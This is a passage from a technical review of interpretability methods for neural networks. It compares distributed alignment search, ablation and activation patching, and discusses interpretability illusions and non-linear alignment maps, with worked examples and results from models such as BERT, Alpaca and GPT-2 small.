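The mask methods learn which features to copy from a fixed set, such as principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, and a sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. DAS instead learns new directions from the counterfactual labels.

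At the best layer, whole-activation patching transfers the answer letter perfectly, so testing only this variable would rank it slightly above DAS. DAS does better on the answer position, and it has a clear advantage on average across layers. However, its lead at the best layer is often small, and on the carry in Gemma-2 2B its best score was 35, below the 43 of a mask over neurons. Mueller and colleagues judged all the carry results for that model to be at chance.

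A small subspace limits how much other information is transplanted with the variable, but this isn't enough, because even a patch along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If base and source differ in only one variable, a change in the output can be traced to that variable, but patching the whole activation also passes this test, because the expected output is the source's own answer. Researchers therefore also need pairs in which other variables differ, to check that the patch leaves those at their base values.

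A third problem is that a search with millions of parameters may fit accidental features of the training pairs. Testing on held-out pairs guards against this. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) describes a complementary control: training a second patch on the same pairs with flipped labels. If that patch scores just as well, the original score is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

### Equality, entailment and prices

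The main experiment in the original DAS paper used a task with four objects, in which the network must decide whether the first two have the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. Geiger and colleagues trained a small feedforward network to perfect accuracy and tested whether it computes the two equalities separately before comparing them. In the 16-neuron first layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 0.88 with one dimension for each equality and 1.00 with eight for each. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and chance was about 0.50. These are the best of three runs, scored on the training pairs.

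A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object and does the rest of the computation at the end, scored close to chance. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the left-hand equality, to test whether that subspace was made up of representations of the individual objects. The second rotation also scored at chance, which suggests that the network had computed the equality itself.

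The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues used a version fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with perfect interchange accuracy for whether the first word entails the second, but a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into representations of the two words. Copying both representations also copies the relation between the words, so the perfect score didn't show that BERT had already computed the relation at that point.

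Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They asked it to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, which it did correctly 85 per cent of the time. Two hypotheses about how the model did this, in which it checks the amount against one or both limits, reached interchange accuracies of 0.90 and 0.86. Two others, based on the midpoint of the range or on the range as a single variable, reached 0.70 and 0.72.

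The gap is informative, but the two lower scores look better than they are. With a random rotation, the first two hypotheses score about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60, because a patch that changes nothing still counts as correct whenever the label matches the answer for the base input. Interchange accuracy is hard to interpret without this baseline.

The strongest evidence from Alpaca is that the learned subspaces worked on new inputs. A rotation trained on one price range scored 0.95 on another. When Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No", the best score was 0.83, close to the model's accuracy of 0.84 on those prompts. They also ran the search on a randomly initialised model of the same architecture, which couldn't do the task. The score there was at most 0.69 on the original task, about what a constant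 answer would achieve, and fell to zero on the changed inputs. The search also found subspaces that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give".

Wu and colleagues argue that an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent identifies a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. The BERT result shows how important that qualification is. A high score on varied held-out pairs establishes that copying the subspace changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, but a researcher still has to rule out rival hypotheses, including ones that break the variable into simpler parts.

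### Three hypotheses about pronouns

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests three rival mechanisms for choosing a pronoun. In a typical prompt, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. A model that binds the pronoun to the person should answer "they", one that repeats the most recent pronoun should answer "she", and one that follows the stereotype for technicians might answer "he". The study used three datasets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one mechanism by making the other two give the same answer on the source prompt.

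In OLMo-2 1B, the results on the recency dataset were easy to interpret, because the recency hypothesis reached an interchange accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.40 for binding and 0.47 for stereotype. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, all three hypotheses scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on all three datasets. Trinley and colleagues concluded that several mechanisms are active at once. This is possible, since DAS trains a separate subspace for each hypothesis and a model may well combine several cues.

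The stereotype scores for Qwen are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers defined each model's stereotypes by the pronoun it preferred for each occupation without context, and Qwen preferred "he" for all 60 occupations except nurse. A patch that always produced "he" would therefore have been wrong only for nurses, even if it carried no information about the occupation. When the researchers froze each learned rotation and tested it on the other datasets, the binding and stereotype mechanisms behaved much alike, while recency behaved differently.

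The study's most prominent result is that the three mechanisms together account for 91 to 99.5 per cent of model behaviour. This figure measures how closely a weighted mixture of the three predictions matches the model's pronoun probabilities after whole-activation patches, with no learned rotation. It supports the view that the three cues jointly predict the output, but it is not an interchange accuracy and doesn't test the subspaces that DAS found.

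### A failed search for the carry

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched for the carry in two versions of Olmo-3 7B as they worked through four-digit additions in writing. The versions were a checkpoint with only supervised fine-tuning and the final model, after preference training and reinforcement learning. The base and source in each pair had opposite carries into the tens or hundreds column, and swapping the carry should have changed only one digit of the answer.

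Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, used 256 more to choose among layers, positions and random seeds, and held out 64 for the final test.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions used, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Interchange accuracy, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Interchange accuracy, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

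The held-out scores correspond to 1 and 8 successes out of 64. They aren't directly comparable with the scores from the price task, because here the model had to produce the exact predicted number, and a patch that changed nothing would score zero. Even so, the search clearly failed. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the failure, since the scores on the tuning pairs were also very low. The subspaces also cover half the activation, which suggests that training found no compact region.

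The activations did contain some information about the carry. At the end of the prompt, linear probes identified the incoming carry with an average accuracy of 71 to 74 per cent, against 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. But Dalton couldn't control the answer with the probe directions either. Replacing the whole activation at eight consecutive tokens in a late layer never produced the complete predicted answer. This failure doesn't rule out a suitable subspace, because a whole-activation patch overwrites information that the model needs from the base. In the AND network, for example, copying everything from (1, 0) into (0, 1) fails although patching along v succeeds.

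A low score therefore counts against the combination of hypothesis, site and search that produced it. The model may spread the carry over several tokens or layers, or it may add without a separate carry. Because it writes out its working, it may also read the carry from earlier text that the patch leaves unchanged. Mueller and colleagues, like Dalton, raise the possibility that the model encodes the carry in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate.

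### Non-linear alignment maps

A more flexible invertible function φ can replace the rotation. The patch then computes φ(x_base) and φ(x_source), swaps the chosen coordinates and applies φ⁻¹. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test is uninformative if φ can be arbitrarily complex, because under the paper's assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task with perfect interchange accuracy.

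The argument relies mainly on two of its assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a sufficiently complex φ can identify the input from its activation and write the value of any variable in the hypothesis into the chosen coordinates. The second is that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it, so after the swap φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that gives the required label. In effect, φ performs the computation hypothesised for the network.

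Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they repeated the equality experiment using invertible neural networks as maps. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell in the later layers, as in the original study, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map still exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network. In a second experiment, small language models had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing.

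Some attempts failed. The score for the hypothesis that the equality network stores only its first object stayed near 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their map. More importantly, the map for the language models scored poorly on test sentences with names that were not in the training set, a failure that did not appear on held-out sentences with familiar names.

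This makes it hard to follow up the failed search for the carry. A non-linear map might well score highly on Dalton's pairs, but that alone wouldn't show that Olmo computes a carry, since a similar map might do as well on an untrained model. Rotations are more restrictive. In the largest language model tested, their interchange accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues took this as an intuitive reason to favour linear representations in that task, but they could not justify it formally, and the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

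## Why the two searches prefer different directions in the same layer

The two searches are simplest to compare on a linear readout, where the score for the behaviour is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, y = w·h. Even here, the direction that lowers y most when ablated usually differs from the one that raises y most when patched.

### The best direction for each intervention

Zero ablation of a unit direction v replaces h with h − (v·h)v. Patching adds (v·d)v to the base activation, where d is the source activation minus the base activation. The effects on the score are therefore:

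- Zero ablation lowers y by (v·h)(w·v).
- Patching raises y by (v·d)(w·v).

The factor w·v, which measures how strongly the readout responds to v, is the same for ablation and patching. In ablation, the other factor is the component of the activation along v, while in patching it is the component along v of the difference between two activations.

Both effects have the form (v·a)(w·v), with a = h or a = d. The best v lies in the plane of a and w, because any part of v outside that plane adds to neither dot product and uses up some of the unit length. Let φ be the angle between w and a, and θ the angle from w to v, measured towards a. Then

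(v·a)(w·v) = |a||w| cos(φ − θ) cos θ = ½|a||w| [cos φ + cos(2θ − φ)]

The effect on the score is largest when θ = φ/2, where the direction bisects the angle between a and w. The removal search therefore returns the bisector of w and the activation h, and the patching search returns the bisector of w and the difference d. These coincide only if h and d point the same way. If the removal search uses a reference value c instead of zero, h − c replaces h. Averaging over many inputs changes little, because a linear score depends only on the mean activation and the mean difference.

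The AND network described earlier shows both preferences. Its readout direction (1, 1) lies at 45 degrees. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the activations differ along the direction at 20 degrees, and the patching loss was lowest at 32.5 degrees, exactly halfway between the two. The direction u that lowered the score most when ablated lies at 55 degrees, between the readout direction and the activation for (1, 1), which is at 65 degrees. Patching u on the same pair raises the score only from −1.20 to −0.06, so the answer stays "false" and the patch fails to transfer the value of p.

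Searching for a k-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction doesn't remove the disagreement. With a linear readout w and a single vector a, the bisector of a and w achieves the largest possible effect on its own, and the other k − 1 dimensions can be any directions perpendicular to both a and w. Two searches might then return subspaces that differ in most of their dimensions for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

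### A two-dimensional example

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An input that produces the behaviour has the activation h⁺ = (1, 3), and an input that doesn't has h⁻ = (−1, 3). The readout w = (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and −1, and a positive score means that the behaviour appears. The second coordinate is the same for both inputs and doesn't affect the score.

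The difference d = (2, 0) is parallel to w, so the patching search selects (1, 0). Patching along that direction raises the score of h⁻ from −1 to 1, which matches the source's score. But h⁺ is almost 72 degrees from w, so a search using zero ablation selects the direction halfway between them, about (0.81, 0.58). The table gives the scores for these two directions and two others. Mean ablation uses the mean of the two activations, (0, 3), as its reference value.

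| Direction | Angle from w | h⁺ after zero ablation | h⁺ after mean ablation | h⁻ after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.81, 0.58) | 36° | −1.08 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| (0.50, 0.87) | 60° | −0.55 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Zero ablation of (0.81, 0.58) lowers the score from 1 to −1.08, the largest drop for any direction, but patching the same direction raises the score of h⁻ only to 0.32. Patching the direction at 60 degrees does not produce the behaviour, though ablating it still stops the behaviour. If a researcher counts only whether the behaviour stops or appears, every direction strictly between 0 and 45 degrees passes both tests.

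The large drop comes from the second coordinate, which is constant and which the readout does not use. Because v has a component along this coordinate, v·h⁺ is 2.57, much more than the 1 that h⁺ has along w. Ablation subtracts 2.57 times v from h⁺, and since v also has a component along w, this makes the score negative. If the second coordinate were 30 instead of 3, the ablation search would select a direction 44 degrees from w. Ablating that direction would lower the score of h⁺ to −14.5, while patching it would raise the score of h⁻ only to 0.03.

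Ablating (0.81, 0.58) also lowers the score of h⁻, from −1 to −1.76. The two scores still differ by 0.68, about a third of the original gap of 2, so the output still depends on which input the network received. Ablating (1, 0) removes the gap by setting both scores to 0. A loss that only rewards a low score on inputs with the behaviour doesn't measure the gap.

In this example, a retain term that covers inputs like h⁻ would push the search further towards (0.81, 0.58), the direction that transfers less. Suppose a sigmoid function turns scores into probabilities. Ablating (1, 0) moves the score of h⁻ to the decision boundary and causes a KL divergence of 0.12 on that input. Ablating (0.81, 0.58) moves the score further from the boundary but causes a KL divergence of only 0.04.

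### When the searches agree

Changing the reference value solves the problem here. Relative to the mean (0, 3), the activation h⁺ is (1, 0), which is parallel to d, so the removal search now selects (1, 0) as well. Ablating it lowers the score only to 0, because the constant second coordinate no longer contributes.

This works for any mean taken over the two classes of input. If a share π of the inputs have the behaviour, the mean activation of that class minus the overall mean is (1 − π) times the difference between the class means, so it is parallel to the difference-in-means direction unless π = 1, when it is zero. The behaviour-free mean that Marshall and colleagues use also works, because subtracting it from the mean activation of the class with the behaviour gives the difference between the class means.

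A mean over unrelated text doesn't guarantee this, and neither does zero. With a reference value of (0, 1), the removal search in the example still selects a direction 32 degrees from w.

The two searches can agree on the wrong direction. When d isn't parallel to w, the patching search also returns a compromise between d, the direction in which the activations differ, and w, the direction the readout uses. Makelov and colleagues proved this for the special case where d and w are perpendicular and the best direction is at 45 degrees to both. A patch can then change the output through a direction along which the network's activations don't normally vary.

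Nonlinear layers can also make the two searches disagree. For a small change to an activation, w can stand for the gradient of the output. The removal search uses the gradient at an input with the behaviour, while the patching search uses the gradient at an input without it, and the two may differ. The gradient approximation is also less reliable for zero ablation when activations lie far from the origin, since the edit may then be much larger than the difference between two inputs.

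### Level and contrast

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved a parallel result for edits that delete part of what a component writes into the residual stream. Each such part is a carrier, a fixed vector vᵢ multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ(x) that depends on the input. If βᵢ is the readout's response to vᵢ, the two interventions on the same receiving input x_B have these effects on the score:

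- Patching from x_A changes it by βᵢ[αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)].
- Ablation changes it by −βᵢαᵢ(x_B).

Khemais calls the first quantity the carrier's contrast and the second its level, and shows that neither bounds the other. A carrier can have a large contrast but a level of zero on the receiving input, or a large level but no contrast.

The theorem assumes that the readout is linear and that deleting one carrier leaves the others unchanged. In a transformer, ablating an attention head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so Khemais derives a separate correction. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) tests the comparison on a pretrained model. Over five instances, it reports a gap of 0.224 to 0.852 between the share of the output that patching recovered and the effect of zero ablation on the same set of components. It treats the gap as a difference between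 the two operations, not as an error in estimating one quantity.

A researcher can avoid the disagreement between searches by choosing the direction first and applying both interventions to it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes this design for testing whether a model's explanation of its own answer depends on a cue in the prompt. The direction is the normalised difference between the probe weights for two cues, fitted on separate data. The interventions are zero ablation and patching from a run with the other cue, and neither has a strength setting that the researcher could increase until an effect appears.

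Even for the same direction, the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. In the linear case, the ratio of the ablation effect to the patching effect is |(v·h)/(v·d)|, whatever the readout. A researcher can compute this ratio from saved activations before either intervention. If it is 10, the ablation effect will be ten times as large because of the geometry, so the difference is not extra evidence that the model depends on the direction.

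### Components that the model needs but that transfer nothing

The difference between level and contrast is greatest for a component that has the same value on every input. Suppose a language model cannot produce coherent text without such a component. Setting it to zero stops refusals along with all other coherent answers, so the component looks necessary for refusal. Patching and mean ablation replace the component's value with the same value, so neither has any effect. A search that uses zero ablation needs a retain term covering ordinary text to avoid choosing this component.

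Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a similar case in real models, although they replaced whole activations instead of directions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image models that represent an image as a sequence of patches. Some versions also have registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image and take over some of the computation about the whole image. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers' activations after every layer, then tested how well simple classifiers could use the model's final activations. The table gives the results for a small DINOv3 model, in per cent.

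| Registers replaced with | Image classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Mean over a dataset | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers lowered classification accuracy by 36.6 points, but replacing them with another image's registers did not lower it. If the replacement registers had carried information about the other image to the classifier, accuracy would have fallen. For these tasks, the model therefore needs plausible values in the registers, but they don't have to come from the input image. A probe could still read class information from individual registers.

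The same controls gave a different result for the token that summarises the whole image. Replacing its activation with the mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1 per cent, which is chance level and the same result as zeroing it. So the harmless replacements were specific to registers, and mean ablation can still detect a component whose values matter. All these results come from classifiers trained on fixed activations, so they do not show whether a model fine-tuned for a task would start to use its registers' content.

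Guo and colleagues turned this distinction into a measure for whole components. They replace a component's activation either with its activation on another prompt or with zero, and compare the mean squared changes in the output. They call the component a content channel if swapping changes the output more, and a substrate if zeroing does.

A linear readout shows what the measure compares. Let r be the component's contribution to the output. If a researcher pairs prompts at random, the mean squared effect of swapping is 2Var(r), and that of zeroing is Var(r) plus the square of r's mean. The difference is

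Var(r) − (mean of r)²

A component thus counts as a content channel if the variation in its contribution exceeds its average contribution. This agrees, up to an error term, with a result that Guo and colleagues prove under a more general model of content and substrate.

In the first MLP of GPT-2 small, swapping affected factual recall 2.31 times as much as zeroing did. Under the linear formula, this ratio can be at most 2 for random pairs. Guo and colleagues chose each source prompt from the ten most similar to the base, so the pairs weren't random, but later layers probably affect the ratio too. When the researchers held the outputs of late attention and MLP layers at their original values, 82 per cent of the swap's effect disappeared. Most of the effect therefore depended on how later layers processed the swapped value, which a fixed w can't describe.

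### Testing for damage and testing for a value

The two searches also differ in the hypothesis they test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both with one formal theory. In this theory, a high-level causal model has a few variables that correspond to parts of the network. This model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on the corresponding part give matching results.

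For ablation, three variables are enough: the input X, the output Y and a binary variable Z. Z is 0 if the component has the value that the input normally gives it, and 1 if the ablation has changed that value. The hypothesis specifies the output as

Y = the predicted degraded output, if Z = 1 and X is an input the concept should affect

Y = the network's normal output, otherwise

Ablation confirms this hypothesis if it causes the predicted degradation and changes nothing else. The model has no variable for the concept itself. For example, ablating the subspace for grammatical number can show that BERT chooses wrong verb forms without it, but not that one value stands for singular and another for plural. In this framework, ablation tests whether a model uses a concept but doesn't describe how.

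Patching needs a variable that takes the concept's values. In the AND network, if a subspace holds p, patching it should produce a particular answer for each of the 16 pairs of base and source. Whether damaging the subspace destroys the answer "true" can be usefully tested only on the input (1, 1), since the network already answers "false" on the other three. Both v and u pass this removal test, though u fails the patching test on one of the pairs above. A removal search therefore has far fewer constraints on the direction it returns.

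Copying a value from another input can still test only for damage, rather than for the effect of the copied value. *Causal Abstraction* classifies resampling as ablation when the researcher uses the copied value only to disrupt the original one, and it classifies causal scrubbing the same way. Causal scrubbing replaces activations throughout a network with activations from randomly chosen inputs, while keeping the value of a hypothesised variable fixed. If the hypothesis is correct, behaviour should survive. The method never changes the variable to test a predicted new output, so even a perfect result doesn't show that changing the variable would have the expected effect.

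This also explains why mean ablation can make the two searches select the same direction without making the two tests equivalent. In the two-dimensional example, both searches select (1, 0). Mean ablation shows that removing the input's own value lowers the score to 0. Only patching tests what a particular value does, and it shows that the source's value raises the score to 1.

### Erasing a value and replacing it with the opposite one

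In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared methods that nullify a property with methods that set it to the opposite value. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" and tested whether it assigned a higher probability to "locks" or "lock". The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of "keys", the noun just before the verb.

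They trained probes on separate data to predict both properties from BERT's activation at the missing verb, and used the probes to score each intervention:

- **Completeness** measures how close the probe for the subject's number comes to the intended result. After replacement it should be certain of the opposite number, and after removal it should give singular and plural equal probability.
- **Selectivity** measures how little the intervention changes the probe's prediction for the other noun.
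- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two.

All three range from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Opposite value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
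| R-LACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods adjust the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the opposite number. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, but moves the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries instead of projecting out their directions. The comparison with INLP is the most informative, because the large difference in completeness comes mainly from what each method does with the directions rather than how it finds them. INLP is slightly more selective than AlterRep, so its lower reliability is entirely due to its lower completeness.

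Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores poorly because no sentence would produce the resulting activations. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives the opposite value, but English has no version of the noun without grammatical number. The probes were therefore trained only on singular and plural activations, and not to give the two values equal probabilities when number is removed.

The scoring also makes it harder for removal to score well. Replacement scores 0.88 for completeness when a probe gives the intended opposite value a probability of 0.88, but removal scores only 0.24 when a probe gives either value that probability. Replacement can move the activation any distance past the probe's boundary, whereas removal has to leave it close to the boundary. So the low scores show that the probes still respond to the ablated activations, but they don't measure how much information BERT could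 still use.

The behavioural results need a similar adjustment. BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6 per cent of the time, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most settings. A perfect reversal should reduce it to zero, because BERT would always choose the wrong form. Perfect removal would leave accuracy at chance, about 50 per cent with two forms, so a smaller drop doesn't by itself mean that removal has failed.

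Unlike patching, AlterRep calculates the new value from classifiers instead of copying it from a real sentence. The study therefore doesn't test the patching search directly, though it does support writing in a specific value over nullifying one. It also covers only one model and one grammatical task. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while INLP and R-LACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

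## Patches that work through pathways the model does not normally use

Patching tests a more specific prediction than ablation does, but a direction can pass a patching test without playing any part in the model's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens. A patch along a direction v changes the output only if base and source differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. A direction can meet these two conditions by mixing two parts that each meet only one of them:

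- A disconnected part varies with the input, but nothing later in the network depends on it.
- A dormant part has the same value on every normal input, but would change the output if something moved it.

Patching along the disconnected part or the dormant part alone has no effect, but patching along their mixture changes the output, because it turns variation in the disconnected part into movement along the dormant part. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the researcher seems to have found where the model stores a variable.

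### A network with three hidden units

Their simplest example is a network that multiplies a number x by the input weights (1, 0, 1) and then applies the output weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden activation is h = (x, 0, x) and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x, so the network copies its input. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0. The third carries x to the output.

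The composite direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. The activation's component along v is x/√2, so a patch from input x′ into input x gives

h′ = (x, 0, x) + ½(x′ − x)(1, 1, 0) = (½(x + x′), ½(x′ − x), x)

y = 2 · ½(x′ − x) + x = x′

The output exactly matches the source's, although the third unit still holds x. The table gives the results for x = 1 and x′ = 5.

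| Direction | Activation after patching | Output after patching | Output after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Composite, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 0 |

Adding an ablation test doesn't expose the problem. Zero ablation along v is the same as patching from the input 0, whose activation is (0, 0, 0). It gives (x/2, −x/2, x) and an output of 0 for every x. Mean ablation is the same as patching from the average input. A researcher who ran both tests would find the composite direction necessary and sufficient, with the same scores as the third unit.

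### The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, using indirect object identification, the recipient-naming task described earlier. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 small finds this name. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and write this position into the residual stream at the last token. Later heads, called name movers, use the position to attend to the other name, which they copy to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

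The position signal has two values, so a single direction could encode it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for such a direction in two places: the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause. A patch that switches the position signal should make the model answer "John". The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training.

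The logit difference is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. It averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the repeated one. The main measure is the percentage of this difference that a patch removes. At 100 per cent the two names score equally on average, and at 200 per cent the difference is completely reversed. A negative value means the patch increased the difference in favour of the correct name.

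The researchers also split each direction into a connected and a disconnected part. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation do not affect the MLP's output. The later layers together read all of the residual stream, so the researchers defined the connected part there as the part that lies in the 192 dimensions read by the three main name movers.

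| What the patch copies | Logit difference removed (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its connected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its disconnected part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its connected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9 | 0.4 |

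Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying a single direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of that direction, which has no effect on its own. The disconnected part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did. For the direction in the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference.

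Other checks support the residual-stream direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads in layers 7 and 8 that detect the name order write different values to the residual-stream direction for the two orders.

Larger subspaces have the same problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62 per cent of the logit difference. The researchers then split each of its basis vectors into a connected and a disconnected part, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. Patching this larger subspace removed only 17 per cent, even though it contains the original one. In the residual stream, the same step changed the reduction in logit difference from 190 to 200 per cent.

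In another test, Makelov and colleagues computed the patch inside an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The search found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. Such a direction therefore depends more on the MLP's position than on its learned weights. When one component passes a signal to a later one through the residual stream, an MLP between them also receives it, and the MLP's output matrix can write to almost any direction in the stream. The researchers therefore expect the effect to be common.

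They also found this effect in an edit that closely resembles ablation. ROME changes a single fact in a model by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate these edits by replacing an activation x with x − (v·x)v. This is zero ablation, except that v need not have length 1. When they removed the disconnected part of v, the edit almost completely stopped working. This would explain why ROME can change a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

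### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test for a disconnected part also rejects valid directions. In the three-unit network, the output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1). The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is plainly valid, but its connected part is just (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector from input 5 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only a fifth of the full change, so the test would classify the valid direction as an illusion.

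That result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues patched along the subspace that the connected part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to that length. Rescaling makes the valid direction look better, although Wu and colleagues state the opposite in a footnote. Patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives an output of 5, the full effect. The composite direction also passes the test, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the composite direction keeps two fifths of its effect, more than the valid direction does. The test fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling, so the objection holds, though not for the reason given.

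Even in the toy network, it is unclear which direction is the real one. Setting the first unit to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and afterwards a patch works along the third unit but not along the composite direction. But removing the component along (−1, 1, −2)/√6 also leaves the output unchanged. The third unit is then 0 for every input, and the patch works only along the composite direction. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x, so more than one part can count as the copy of x. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates makes the composite direction look like the genuine one. Their argument therefore depends on real models, where the competing directions belong to different components and researchers have independent evidence about what those components do.

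Wu and colleagues consider a search in GPT-2 small a failure if its interchange accuracy is only 4.2 per cent. The model solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time, and their earlier searches in Alpaca had scored far higher. When they repeated the experiment, interchange accuracy was about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. A researcher who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction. They add that a patch can remove half of the logit difference without changing behaviour, for example by lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025.

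Their example differs greatly from this case. Removing 46.7 per cent of a logit difference of 3.5 lowers the odds of the correct name from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, a large change for one component. A result in the replication also weakens their argument. When they searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0 per cent. But when they searched all the heads jointly, leaving out head 6 or head 10 reduced accuracy the most, and Wang and colleagues had already identified both as sources of the position signal. If 4 per cent means that the MLP contains nothing relevant, 0 per cent should rule out these heads too. A graded measure is better when several components share a task, but the low accuracy does show that the MLP direction rarely controlled the answer.

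Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The result shows that some direction can turn one chosen answer into another, but not that the direction represents anything that generalises to other facts.

Wu and colleagues' broadest objection is that this geometry is ordinary. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. Faithful representations will therefore often have a disconnected part, so finding one is weak evidence against a direction.

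This doesn't explain the result for the whole MLP, however. The prompts differ only in name order, so copying the whole activation copies the position information and nothing that should interfere with it. Yet copying the whole activation didn't move the model towards the other name. The MLP might contain two subspaces that carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this for a particular layer, but they find it implausible for every MLP in such a position, especially since random weights produce the same effect. The comparison with the whole layer is therefore better evidence against the MLP direction than the size of the direction's disconnected part is.

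### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

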